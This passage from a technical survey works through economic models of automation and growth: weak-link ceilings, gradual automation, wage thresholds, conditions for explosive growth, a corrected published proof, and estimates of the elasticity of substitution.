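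The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, and nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At 0.7, the ceiling for 99 per cent automation would be 4.6 million times the number of researchers. The studies they cite estimate how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. The mean estimate in one meta-analysis is 0.3, and recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper bounds, because firms respond to higher wages partly by automating more tasks, which raises the measured elasticity. They also cite computing's share of American business income, which rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, while computing power grew enormously. This is consistent with a σ below one but doesn't determine its value.

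An economy may take a very long time to approach its ceiling. In the next example, the economy has one unit of research labour and 1,000 units of research capital, σ is 0.5, and capital grows by 3 per cent a year whatever happens to ideas.

| Year | Research input, b = 99% | Research input, b = 100% | Growth of research input, b = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 926 | 1,001 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 3,090 | 4,385 | 2.1% |
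| 100 | 6,620 | 19,220 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 9,740 | 369,000 | 0.1% |

Total research over the first century is 1.8 times as large with complete automation as with 99 per cent automation. At an idea difficulty of 3, complete automation makes the stock of ideas at most 23 per cent larger by year 100 and at most 2.2 times as large by year 200. Going from 99 to 100 per cent mainly affects growth in the distant future, while the much larger gain from reaching 99 per cent comes sooner.

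The example understates the difference in one respect, because better ideas would also speed up capital accumulation. If machines also made all the goods, capital would grow faster and faster, and the two paths would separate earlier.

In goods production, an economy can stop growing before output reaches its ceiling. Suppose machines do 99 per cent of the tasks, σ is 0.5, people save 20 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. Without new ideas, growth ends when capital equals four years' output. Output per worker is then about 7,550 times what one worker produces without machines, compared with a ceiling of 10,000 times.

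### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

The share of tasks that machines perform with near-infinite productivity is hard to observe, so Jones and Tonetti work with the share of GDP that goes to a group of tasks, which national accounts record. They ask how much output would rise if productivity on those tasks became infinite today while the output of every other task stayed the same.

The comparison with a road trip gives the answer for σ = 0.5. A group's share of GDP corresponds to its share of the travel time. If a third of the trip becomes instantaneous, the rest takes two-thirds as long as the whole trip did, and average speed rises by half. For other values of σ, the quantity that adds up across tasks is X^ρ instead of travel time. Tasks worth a share s of GDP contribute a share s of Y^ρ, and this contribution vanishes when their output becomes infinite. The remainder is (1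 − s)·Y^ρ, so output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

For small s, the gain is roughly s·σ/(1 − σ), which equals s when σ = 0.5. The table applies the formula to several values of s.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third of GDP | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of GDP | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
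| 95% of GDP | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so an unlimited supply would make the country about 2 per cent richer at σ = 0.5 and less than 1 per cent richer at σ = 0.3. The second row is Jones and Tonetti's example of cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work. They report a gain of 18 per cent at σ = 0.3, although the formula gives 19 per cent when rounded.

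Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that printed Jones's essay, reports a similar example from the essay. Replacing all cognitive labour, here counted as half of all inputs, raises GDP by 19 per cent. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites in a critique of Jones and Tonetti's paper. A larger share of GDP and a lower elasticity therefore produce almost the same gain as before.

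Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. At σ = 0.5, infinite productivity on tasks that make up half of GDP doubles output, and extending it to 95 per cent raises output another tenfold. Jones therefore argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, so the large benefits come late.

### Why the two exponents differ

The ceiling on research has the exponent 1/(1 − σ), which is larger by one than the exponent in Jones and Tonetti's formula, σ/(1 − σ). The two can be compared in an economy where people at first do every task and spread their labor evenly, so that a share b of tasks is also a share b of GDP. Machines then become infinitely productive at that share of the tasks.

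If nobody changes jobs, output rises only because the automated tasks are no longer weak links, and it rises by a factor of (1/(1 − b))^(σ/(1 − σ)). If everyone moves to the tasks that still need people, each of those tasks has 1/(1 − b) times as many workers as before. This multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − b), which is why the exponents differ by 1. With b at 99 per cent and σ at 0.5, both factors are 100, as in the road example. With σ at 0.3 and the same b, output rises 7.2-fold if workers stay in their jobs and 720-fold if they move.

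The cognitive-work example also includes tasks that machines already perform. These tasks are worth a third of GDP, and they limit the gain as long as the capital stock is fixed. The next table adds the missing adjustments one at a time. It assumes that half of all workers do cognitive work and that these workers would be as good at the remaining human tasks as the people already doing them.

| Change | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
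|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks become infinitely productive | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Freed workers also move to the other human tasks | 1.48 | 2 |
| Capital for the other tasks also becomes unlimited | 3.2 | 6 |

Jones and Tonetti's calculation is closest to what would happen in the first months or years, before people had retrained and firms had built more machines. Its assumption of infinite productivity is generous, but automating cognitive work could still bring a gain of more than 19 per cent. The ceiling is closer to what would happen after everyone had adjusted, but it probably overstates the gain from moving workers to other jobs, since a former programmer may be a poor electrician or nurse.

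The software figure covers only tasks that software performs now. If cheap software took over part of an accountant's job, the relevant share of GDP would exceed 2 per cent, and if it sped up research, the stock of ideas would grow as well. The formula includes neither effect. Conversable Economist presents these calculations among the reasons to expect modest growth effects for a decade or two, but the calculations contain no dates, so that forecast must depend on separate judgements about how fast machines will take over further tasks.

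### Growth with a permanent human share

Once machines are plentiful and b has stopped rising, output per person can grow only as fast as people improve at the tasks they still do. In an example from Jones and Tonetti, machines never take over 5 per cent of tasks, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, even if productivity on the other 95 per cent is infinite.

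That rate seems to have been low. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, people's improvement at given tasks, together with other productivity growth that did not come from better machines, added at most −0.1 per cent a year. This excludes the effect of more schooling, which official statistics count as additional labour. Jones and Tonetti think that, without a computer, a graduate today would probably not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate of 1950.

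They also estimate what would have happened if b had stopped rising in 1950. In this case, machines improve as quickly as they actually did, but only on the tasks they had already taken over. At least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional capital and labour do not explain, would have disappeared by 2023. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, compared with an actual 42 per cent.

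The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Jones and Tonetti obtained the history of b by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each decade. If automation proceeded at half the pace they found, the minimum gap between the rates at which machines and people improved drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The share of growth lost is 57 per cent at σ = 0.1 and 134 per cent at σ = 0.5, and a loss above 100 per cent means that productivity would have fallen. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have carried on as before, although with no new tasks to automate they would have had good reason to look for ways to make workers more productive.

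Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work may need people for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and teaching kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth depends on, and argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link. If machines did everything equally well, σ would drop out of the formulas. But Bayesian Investor also expects limits such as energy to restrain growth after that, and the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs would then matter in the same way.

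People might also improve faster at the tasks they keep. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that inventors have strong incentives to focus on bottleneck tasks, and that people often use AI as a partner within a task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, either a person or a machine does each task, and new ideas raise productivity across all tasks. If AI tools made researchers 1 per cent more productive each year at their remaining tasks, the ceiling on research would rise by 1 per cent a year. With λ at 1 and an idea difficulty of 3, this would add a third of a percentage point to the long-run growth of ideas, even if b never changed again.

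## Automation that approaches completion without reaching it

Growth stalls in those examples because the human share of tasks stops shrinking. Suppose instead that machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year:

db/dt = θ·(1 − b)

With θ at 1 per cent, people's share of tasks halves about every 69 years but never reaches zero. Aghion, Jones and Jones set the rate of automation outside the model. They could have made it depend on research effort, but they thought too little was known about how research leads to automation.

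### Steady growth from a shrinking human share

When b is fixed, output cannot pass C·L, where C = (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ)). Now this ceiling rises. The human share, 1 − b, shrinks at the rate θ, so C grows at the rate θ/(1 − σ), while B, the multiplier on capital, settles at one. Automation then has the same effect as a steady improvement in workers. Capital accumulates in step with output, and if the labour force is constant and no other technology improves,

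growth rate of Y = θ/(1 − σ)

With θ at 1 per cent and σ at 0.5, output grows by 2 per cent a year.

To find capital's share of income, divide the production function through by Y^ρ:

1 = (BK/Y)^ρ + (CL/Y)^ρ

The first term is the capital share and the second is the labour share. If people save 20 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, the ratio of capital to output settles at 0.2/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 2.86. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, so the capital share is 1/2.86, or 35 per cent.

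The table shows this economy over time, starting when people do every task. The economy has one worker and begins with 2.86 units of capital.

| Year | Tasks people still do | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 50 | 61% | 2.6 | 5% |
| 100 | 37% | 6.4 | 14% |
| 200 | 14% | 41 | 26% |
| 300 | 5% | 277 | 31% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 14,400 | 34% |

Growth stays between about 1.8 and 2 per cent a year throughout, even though machines take over almost all the work. By year 500, people do less than 1 per cent of tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because their remaining tasks are weak links. Automated tasks keep their share of spending only because machines continue to take over new ones.

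### Research with ever fewer human tasks

The same timetable can apply to research. With S researchers, research input is F(BK, CS), and if capital is plentiful enough, it becomes proportional to C·S. Its growth rate is then g_C + g_S, where g_C is the growth rate of C and g_S that of the number of researchers. Aghion and his co-authors set λ to one, so the formula for long-run growth in ideas becomes

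g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ)

Without automation, g_C is zero and only a growing number of researchers can sustain growth. Automation allows a constant number to sustain it, because the two effects in the road example accumulate every year as fewer tasks depend on people and the same people concentrate on those tasks. When σ is 0.5, each effect adds θ to the growth rate of research input. If θ is 1 per cent, research input therefore grows as fast with a constant staff as it would without automation if the staff grew by 2 per cent a year.

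Complete and asymptotic automation can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose λ is 1, idea difficulty is 0.5 and the number of researchers is constant. If machines do all the research from some date on, output reaches infinity at a finite date. If machines instead take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, ideas grow by 2/0.5, or 4 per cent a year, indefinitely. Output stays finite at every date in this second case because research input can never exceed C·S, which grows only exponentially.

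The formula requires capital to grow faster than C·S, which Aghion and colleagues say is true for a wide range of parameter values, for example whenever φ is above zero. The economy-wide estimate of φ is near −2, so that example doesn't cover it. At an idea difficulty of 3, with researchers and the population both growing by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives 1 per cent growth in ideas. But workers alone make the goods in this version of the model, so capital grows only as fast as ideas and population together, or 2 per cent a year, while C·S grows by 3 per cent. Capital therefore becomes the scarce input in research, and ideas grow at half the rate of population, or 0.5 per cent a year, as derived earlier for complete automation. With a constant population, growth in ideas would fade to zero.

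Automating goods production at the same pace removes this problem. Output and capital then both grow at g_A + g_C plus population growth. With a constant population, ideas grow by 0.67 per cent a year and capital by 2.67 per cent, which is more than the 2 per cent that research requires. Gradual automation of research can therefore sustain growth at realistic levels of idea difficulty, but only if something else, such as automation in the rest of the economy, makes capital grow fast enough.

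### When capital falls behind

Goods production has a similar limit. Capital grows at s·Y/K − δ, and output per unit of capital is highest when machines do everything. In the example, it is then one, so capital cannot grow faster than s − δ in the long run. With saving at 20 per cent and wear at 5 per cent, that is 15 per cent a year. Steady growth at θ/(1 − σ) is possible only if capital can match it, which requires

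θ ≤ (1 − σ)·(s − δ)

The limit on θ in the example is 7.5 per cent. If automation is faster than that, C·L outgrows capital, and machines become the scarce input instead of people. The capital share goes to one and output grows at s − δ, as in the AK model. Aghion and his co-authors mention this case in a footnote and credit Pascual Restrepo with working it out.

Long-run growth is therefore the smaller of θ/(1 − σ) and s − δ. Doubling θ from 1 to 2 per cent doubles growth, but doubling it from 10 to 20 per cent leaves long-run growth at 15 per cent. An economy that automates fast enough eventually grows at the same rate as one that has automated everything, although people still do some tasks at every date.

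The elasticity of substitution affects all of these results. The table keeps θ at 1 per cent in the first two columns of results.

| σ | Growth | Capital share | Highest θ that capital can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 7% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 35% | 7.5% |
| 0.7 | 3.3% | 69% | 4.5% |

The assumption that one machine makes one unit of output a year matters as much. If a machine makes half a unit, as in Coefficient Giving's example of an AK economy, capital can grow by at most 5 per cent a year. The limit on θ falls from 7.5 to 2.5 per cent, and the capital share at a θ of 1 per cent doubles to 70 per cent. In the model, a capital share of around one-third is therefore possible, but not guaranteed, when automation is nearly complete.

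People might also save more when automation is fast, because machines then earn more. Suppose they follow the saving rule described earlier, with impatience at 2 per cent a year and η at 2, and output per machine is again one unit. At a θ of 1 per cent, they save 21 per cent of output, so the fixed rate of 20 per cent was a good approximation. At 7.5 per cent, they save 33 per cent, and the capital share settles at 61 per cent instead of approaching 100 per cent. Capital falls behind only when θ exceeds about 23 per cent a year.

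Automation could instead reduce saving by taking income from the people who save. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), Edhan and Hellman ask when machine owners save enough to pay for further automation without workers' saving. In the example with a θ of 1 per cent, investment takes 20 per cent of output and machine owners receive 35 per cent, so they would have to save 57 per cent of their income to fund all the investment. Until they do, automation depends partly on workers' saving, and very fast automation could reduce the wages that help to finance it. But automation also moves income to machine owners, and if they save enough of it, automation can pay for itself more easily even when the latest step lowers output.

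Edhan and Hellman also cite 2023 work by Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens on how income is distributed under asymptotically complete automation when some people face greater financial frictions than others.

In other models, labour's share of income falls towards zero even though automation is never finished. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data that make machines more productive. Automation is complete only in the limit, and the capital share approaches one because machines take over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh the falling price of what they already make. In *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (Mookherjee and Ray, 2021), capital accumulation drives automation. Workers can keep moving to occupations that are not yet automated, and there may always be some left. But if people do not spend a growing share of their income on what those occupations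 produce, demand for human skills cannot keep up with the growth of capital.

### When machines also improve

The steady growth in the first table comes entirely from machines taking over new tasks, and the machines never get better. Aghion and his co-authors call this assumption too extreme, since farmers went from the plough to the tractor, the combine harvester and satellite guidance.

They suggest that growth could stay balanced if machines improved at exactly the rate at which B declines. But that decline slows as automation proceeds, so machines would have to improve ever more slowly, rather than at a constant rate, to match it. With θ at 1 per cent and σ at 0.5, B falls by 2 per cent a year when half of tasks are automated, by 0.2 per cent when 90 per cent are, and by 0.02 per cent when 99 per cent are.

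If machines improve at a constant rate instead, their output keeps getting cheaper and the capital share falls towards zero. Growth remains θ/(1 − σ), because output still cannot exceed C·L. Better machines also raise the limit on how fast capital can grow, so capital eventually catches up however large θ is. Growth may accelerate while capital catches up, but only until human tasks limit output again.

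Complete automation removes that ceiling, and steadily improving machines then lead to the Type I explosion derived earlier. Such an explosion can also happen without complete automation, but θ must then rise. In a second simulation, Aghion and colleagues let technology, A, improve by 2 per cent a year in all tasks and choose the path of b that keeps the capital share constant. Output growth is then

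g_Y = g_A + b·g_K

where g_K is the growth rate of capital. If capital roughly keeps pace with output, growth is about g_A/(1 − b), the same multiplier as in Zeira's model. It is 4 per cent when half of tasks are automated, 8 per cent when three-quarters are, and 20 per cent when nine-tenths are.

To keep the capital share constant, the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year, θ, must equal (1 − σ)·b·g_K. With σ at 0.5, θ must rise from 1 to 3 to 9 per cent over the same three stages. As b approaches one, capital starts to lag, so growth no longer follows the multiplier. But with a constant capital share, output per machine rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of capital also keeps rising. People still perform some tasks at every date, but growth has no upper bound.

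Aghion and his co-authors call this a knife-edge case, because b must follow one exact path. They come closer to the historical record with a simulation that alternates thirty years of automation with thirty years without it, while A grows by 0.4 per cent a year. At the end of some automation periods, the capital share is high and growth is slow, much as in the United States in recent years. They chose the parameters to produce this pattern, so the simulation shows only that the model can do so.

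### How complex the remaining tasks are

A constant θ is convenient but needs a justification. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) base one on the complexity of human work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task people can.) They rank tasks by how much computation each requires and assume that machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, which rises exponentially, as computing power has. Whether automation is ever completed then depends on how many very complex tasks there are.

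In one case, the complexity of human tasks has no maximum and follows a Pareto distribution. Each doubling of the limit on the complexity machines can handle then leaves the same fraction of the remaining tasks out of reach. If this limit doubles every two years and each doubling automates 2 per cent of the remaining tasks, θ, the share of remaining tasks automated each year, is about 1 per cent. Aghion and his co-authors assumed this timetable.

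In the other case, human work has a maximum complexity, perhaps because human brains do, and machines with the same exponential progress reach that maximum in a finite time. Korinek and Suh set this time at 20 years in their baseline scenario and 5 years in an aggressive one, following predictions by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They assume that machines take over the same number of tasks each year until none are left. In the baseline scenario, machines therefore take over the remaining tasks at a rate of 5 per cent a year at the start, 10 per cent after ten years and 20 per cent after fifteen, and the rate rises without limit towards the end.

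Nobody has measured the distribution of task complexity, and the first years of automation may look much alike whether its tail is long or short. Slow progress today could mean that there is a long tail of complex tasks, or that the tail is short and machines have only begun to work through it.

### The race between automation and capital

For output, a fast enough approach to completion leads to the same long-run growth as completion itself. Wages are more sensitive. With capital and labour fixed, automation has two effects on them. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and it crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker less scarce. In the production function used here, the wage is

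w = [Y·(1 − b)/L]^(1/σ)

so it rises only if output per worker grows faster than the human share of tasks shrinks. The next table applies this to one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital, one worker and σ at 0.2.

| Automated share b | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 91% | 11 | 1 |

The wage rises almost sevenfold, then falls by about 85 per cent as b goes from 82 to 91 per cent. At that point, people and machines become interchangeable at the margin and earn the same, so further automation no longer affects wages.

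Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, find a similar peak in wages in a more general setting. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share at which wages are highest depends on capital per worker. While the labour share is above that level, further automation lowers it but raises wages. They argue that a falling labour share is more likely to accompany rising wages than falling ones.

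More capital postpones the fall in wages. People stay scarcer than machines as long as K/L exceeds b/(1 − b). This takes more than one machine per worker when half of tasks are automated, 99 when 99 per cent are, and 999 when 99.9 per cent are. Enough capital can keep wages above what a machine earns for any b below one, but no amount can when b equals one. For wages, complete automation therefore differs in kind from near-complete automation, even if output hardly changes.

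With asymptotic automation, the outcome depends on whether machines accumulate faster than human tasks disappear. Korinek and Suh derive two thresholds for θ. These are 7.5 and 15 per cent in the earlier example, where σ is 0.5, saving is 20 per cent, depreciation is 5 per cent and each machine produces one unit of output.

| θ | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
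| 1% | 2% | 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | approaches 100% |
| 12.5% | 15% | 5% | approaches 100% |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | approaches 100% |

Below 7.5 per cent, faster automation is better for wages. Between 7.5 and 15 per cent, faster automation reduces wage growth, but wages still rise for ever while labour's share of income goes to zero. (Korinek and Suh state in their proposition that the labour share goes to one in this range, but their proof implies that it goes to zero.) Above 15 per cent, labour stops being scarce at a finite date, even though there are always some tasks that machines can't do. Wages then fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

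If automation is complete at a finite date, wages must collapse before then, because the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year eventually exceeds any rate at which capital can grow. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages rise slightly at first and collapse before the twentieth year. In their aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years. In both scenarios, output then grows by 18 per cent a year, because a machine makes half a unit of output a year and people save 56 per cent of total output. In their business-as-usual scenario, with a θ of 1 per cent, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages grow nearly as fast.

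In another scenario, wages collapse and then recover. Machines quickly take over a large fraction of tasks, but law or custom reserves a long tail of others for people. Workers crowd into these remaining tasks before there are enough machines to make labor scarce, so wages fall as they do in the aggressive scenario. Wages start rising again around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. A fall in wages is therefore not evidence that automation will soon be complete.

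These results treat all workers as alike. Korinek and Suh also consider people who differ in the most complex task they can do. Once machines can do every task a person can, that person earns only what it would cost to use a machine instead. If machines never reach the most complex tasks, but fewer and fewer people can do the remaining ones, wages rise without limit for a shrinking group and fall to the cost of a machine for nearly everyone else.

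A government could try to keep θ at the pace that maximises wage growth, the lower of the two thresholds. Korinek and Suh calculate that, in the baseline scenario, the government would let automation run freely until about the fourteenth year and then hold it back. Wages would grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost everything that complete automation could have produced.

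## When an explosion needs only partial automation

A few remaining human tasks can limit the whole economy only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. When σ is exactly one, output is still zero if any task is left undone, but doing enough of the other tasks can make up for a shortage of any one task. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that output can then become infinite in finite time while people still do part of the work in both goods production and research.

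### How ideas and capital reinforce each other

With σ at one, both production functions take the Cobb–Douglas form from Zeira's model:

Y = A^κ · K^α · L^(1 − α)

dA/dt = K^ξ · A^φ

The numbers of workers and researchers are constant here, so researchers contribute a constant factor, which the second equation omits. κ is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1 per cent, with capital and labour held fixed; earlier examples set it to one. α is the automated share b in goods production. ξ is the automated share in research multiplied by λ, the returns to parallel research, so it equals that share when λ is one.

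Trammell and Korinek find the condition for an explosion by asking how much capital the economy's output can sustain. With a constant saving rate, capital is roughly proportional to output, so K is proportional to A^κ · K^α. Dividing by K^α and solving for K gives

K ∝ A^(κ/(1 − α))

Now put this into the idea production function and divide by A:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(κξ/(1 − α) − (1 − φ))

This is the one-variable equation for a singularity again. The exponent is positive, and the explosion is Type II, when

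γ = κξ / ((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1

γ measures the strength of a feedback loop. A 1 per cent increase in ideas eventually raises capital by κ/(1 − α) per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in capital eventually raises ideas by ξ/(1 − φ) per cent. Multiplying the two gives γ. If γ is one-half, a 1 per cent gain in ideas leads to a further 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent, and the total comes to 2 per cent. If γ is two, the further gains are 2 per cent, then 4 per cent, and they keep growing. At exactly one, growth is exponential. Below one, growth fades towards zero unless the population grows.

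### How large the automated shares must be

In an example from Aghion and colleagues, α, ξ and φ are all one-half. This makes γ equal to 2κ, so an explosion requires only that κ exceed one-half, even though people still do half the work in each sector. But a φ of one-half implies an idea difficulty of 0.5, while the economy-wide estimate is about 3. At a difficulty of 3, with κ equal to one and α equal to ξ, γ is α/(3(1 − α)), so an explosion requires α and ξ to exceed three-quarters.

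If machines do the same share b of tasks in both sectors and κ is one, the threshold depends only on the ratio λ/(1 − φ):

b > 1 / (1 + λ/(1 − φ))

The threshold is 75 per cent at the economy-wide ratio of 1/3, 62.5 per cent at the ratio of 3/5 that corrects for researchers' ability, and 17 per cent at the ratio of 5 for semiconductors. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a Cobb–Douglas model with a threshold of 13 per cent, which the formula here would give only if the ratio were about 6.7.

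The automated shares of research and goods production need not be equal. At a difficulty of 3, if machines do all the research and λ is one, they must also do more than two-thirds of the tasks in goods production for an explosion. If ξ is only 0.1, they must do about 97 per cent. Labour currently receives roughly two-thirds of income, so α is about one-third in a Cobb–Douglas economy. γ could then be at most one-half, even if research were completely automated.

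The next table assumes a difficulty of 3, κ and λ of one, and the same automated share in both sectors. Below the threshold, it shows long-run growth when the population grows by 1 per cent a year. Above the threshold, it assumes that the population is constant, capital initially grows by 5 per cent a year and machines do not wear out.

| Automated share b | γ | Long-run growth of output per person | Years to the singularity |
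|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.17 | 0.6% | – |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1% | – |
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.7% | – |
| 70% | 0.78 | 5% | – |
| 74% | 0.95 | 25% | – |
| 76% | 1.06 | – | 2,000 |
| 80% | 1.33 | – | 400 |
| 90% | 3 | – | 133 |
| 100% | infinite | – | 80 |

Crossing the threshold makes little immediate difference. An economy with 74 per cent automation would take centuries to approach 25 per cent growth, and one with 76 per cent would take two thousand years to reach a singularity. Going from 80 to 90 per cent would affect people alive at the time far more than going from 74 to 76 per cent.

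These are the shares of tasks that machines actually perform, which can be much smaller than the shares they could perform. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* gives the example of doormen, whom expensive buildings still employ even though automatic doors are common.

The thresholds also assume that productivity growth has stayed level because ideas are getting harder to find. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell describes a rival explanation, in which a larger population develops more products, so research effort per product stays the same. In one version, research on each product has a speed limit like the one described earlier, so partial automation could not cause a Type II explosion. Trammell guesses that increasing difficulty explains most but not all of the fall in research productivity.

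### An error in the published proof

The derivation above takes a shortcut, because capital lags behind output during an explosion. A full proof has to show that γ is still the right test when it does. Aghion and colleagues tried to reuse their argument for automated research, in which they multiplied the two growth rates together. Without wear, and leaving out constants, the product is now

(growth rate of A) · (growth rate of K) = K^ξ/A^(1 − φ) · A^κ/K^(1 − α)

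Suppose ideas grow faster than capital. The square of their growth rate then exceeds this product. To obtain an expression in A alone, the chapter divides the right-hand side by K, which eventually exceeds one, and then replaces every remaining K with the larger quantity A. After the division, all the powers of K are in denominators, so both steps make the right-hand side smaller and the inequality still holds. The final step is to collect the powers of A, and the working paper that Jones and his co-authors circulated in 2017 already gives the result as A^(γ − 1). The powers actually add up to

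A^(κ + α + ξ + φ − 3)

If α, ξ and φ are each ½ and κ is 1, that exponent is −½, while γ − 1 is 1. The valid inequality therefore gives only a lower bound on growth that shrinks as ideas accumulate, which is not evidence of an explosion.

The published inequality is also false. In this example capital eventually grows faster than ideas, a case the chapter handles by swapping the roles of A and K. The inequality then implies that capital's growth rate rises faster than the square root of capital, but it rises only with the sixth root. The condition on γ is correct, but the argument greatly overstates the explosion's speed.

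Trammell noticed the mistake and supplied another proof. In an annotated copy of the chapter, Jones marks the last step as wrong and thanks Trammell for both. The proof appears in an appendix to the 2023 survey by Trammell and Korinek, and it follows how the growth rates themselves change. With κ at one, and writing g_A and g_K for the growth rates of ideas and capital,

growth rate of g_K = g_A − (1 − α)·g_K

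growth rate of g_A = ξ·g_K − (1 − φ)·g_A

If both growth rates are rising, both right-hand sides are positive, and combining them gives γ > 1. If both are falling, γ must be below one. It is also conceivable that one rises for ever while the other falls for ever. But each would then keep the other within bounds, both would settle at positive constants, and that can happen only if γ is exactly one. So when γ is above one, both growth rates must eventually rise together. (The appendix says that they do so at every date. This is not true of an economy that starts with very little capital, where capital's growth rate falls at first, but the rest of the proof works if it starts from a later date.)

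Once both growth rates are rising, capital (K) grows no faster than A^(1/(1 − α)) and no slower than A^((1 − φ)/ξ). The original argument compared K with A itself and lacked these bounds. Substituting whichever bound suits the parameters shows that the growth rate of ideas exceeds a positive power of A, which is enough for a singularity.

Jones was glad that the proof was not trivial but suspected that a cleaner one existed, and used the problem to test AI models. In Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, the solution comes from a conversation with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. The model replaced capital with k = K^(1 − α) and ideas with a = A^(1 − φ). This change of variables removes each quantity's diminishing returns to itself. When K^(1 − α) is differentiated, for example, the factor K^(−α) appears and cancels the K^α in production. Apart from constants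 and wear, what remains is

dk/dt = a^(κ/(1 − φ))

da/dt = k^(ξ/(1 − α))

The product of the two exponents is γ. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating, as in the case where machines do everything, shows that da/dt is proportional to a power of a. That power is greater than one exactly when γ > 1, and a then reaches infinity in finite time. Wear doesn't prevent this, because it subtracts only a fixed multiple of k from dk/dt, and the other term eventually outgrows it. The ChatGPT proof obtains the same relation with a slightly longer derivation.

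### When σ is above one

If σ is above one, growth can explode without machines taking over any new tasks. As capital grows, the production function F(BK, CL) approaches BK, whereas with σ below one it approaches CL. Suppose machines do a third of the tasks and σ is 2. B is then one-third, so output is at least A·K/3 even without labor. This is the AK model with machines a third as productive, so the results for complete automation carry over. Trammell and Korinek find a Type II explosion however hard ideas are to find, as long as research uses some capital.

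If σ is above one only in research, ξ effectively rises to λ, because capital eventually performs nearly all research. If goods production is Cobb–Douglas, whether an explosion occurs also depends on α. At the economy-wide ratio of 1/3, α must exceed two-thirds for an explosion.

One reason Aghion and colleagues concentrate on σ below one is that growth could otherwise explode without automation. Trammell and Korinek object that growth theorists habitually set aside any model in which growth is not constant, even though growth was much slower before the Industrial Revolution than after it. The objection is fair, but recent history is evidence against a high σ. Capital per worker has risen enormously, which with σ well above one should have accelerated growth and pushed labour's share of income towards zero.

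A σ only slightly above one is harder to rule out this way. With a saving rate of 20 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent, if σ is 2, machines that do a third of the tasks can multiply without people once A exceeds 0.75. If σ is 1.25, B is only 1/81, and A must exceed about 20. With σ this low, an economy could go a long time before showing any sign that capital can grow on its own.

### What the estimates of σ measure

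Most direct estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 of them from 121 studies. The average elasticity is 0.9, which would make Cobb–Douglas a reasonable approximation. But they attribute this high figure to publication bias, to studies that rely on differences between countries, and to studies that omit the condition that firms add capital until the last unit earns only what it costs. They estimate that studies without these problems would average 0.3.

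The correction matters more than the number of studies because it moves σ from a value at which the last few tasks hardly hold growth back to one at which they hold it back severely. Trammell and Korinek describe capital and labour as at least weak complements today, meaning that σ is no higher than one. They consider the evidence to be against Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman, who have argued that σ is already above one.

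Replacing labour with capital is also different from replacing one task with another. In the task model, capital per worker is

K/L = (b/(1 − b)) · (w/r)^σ

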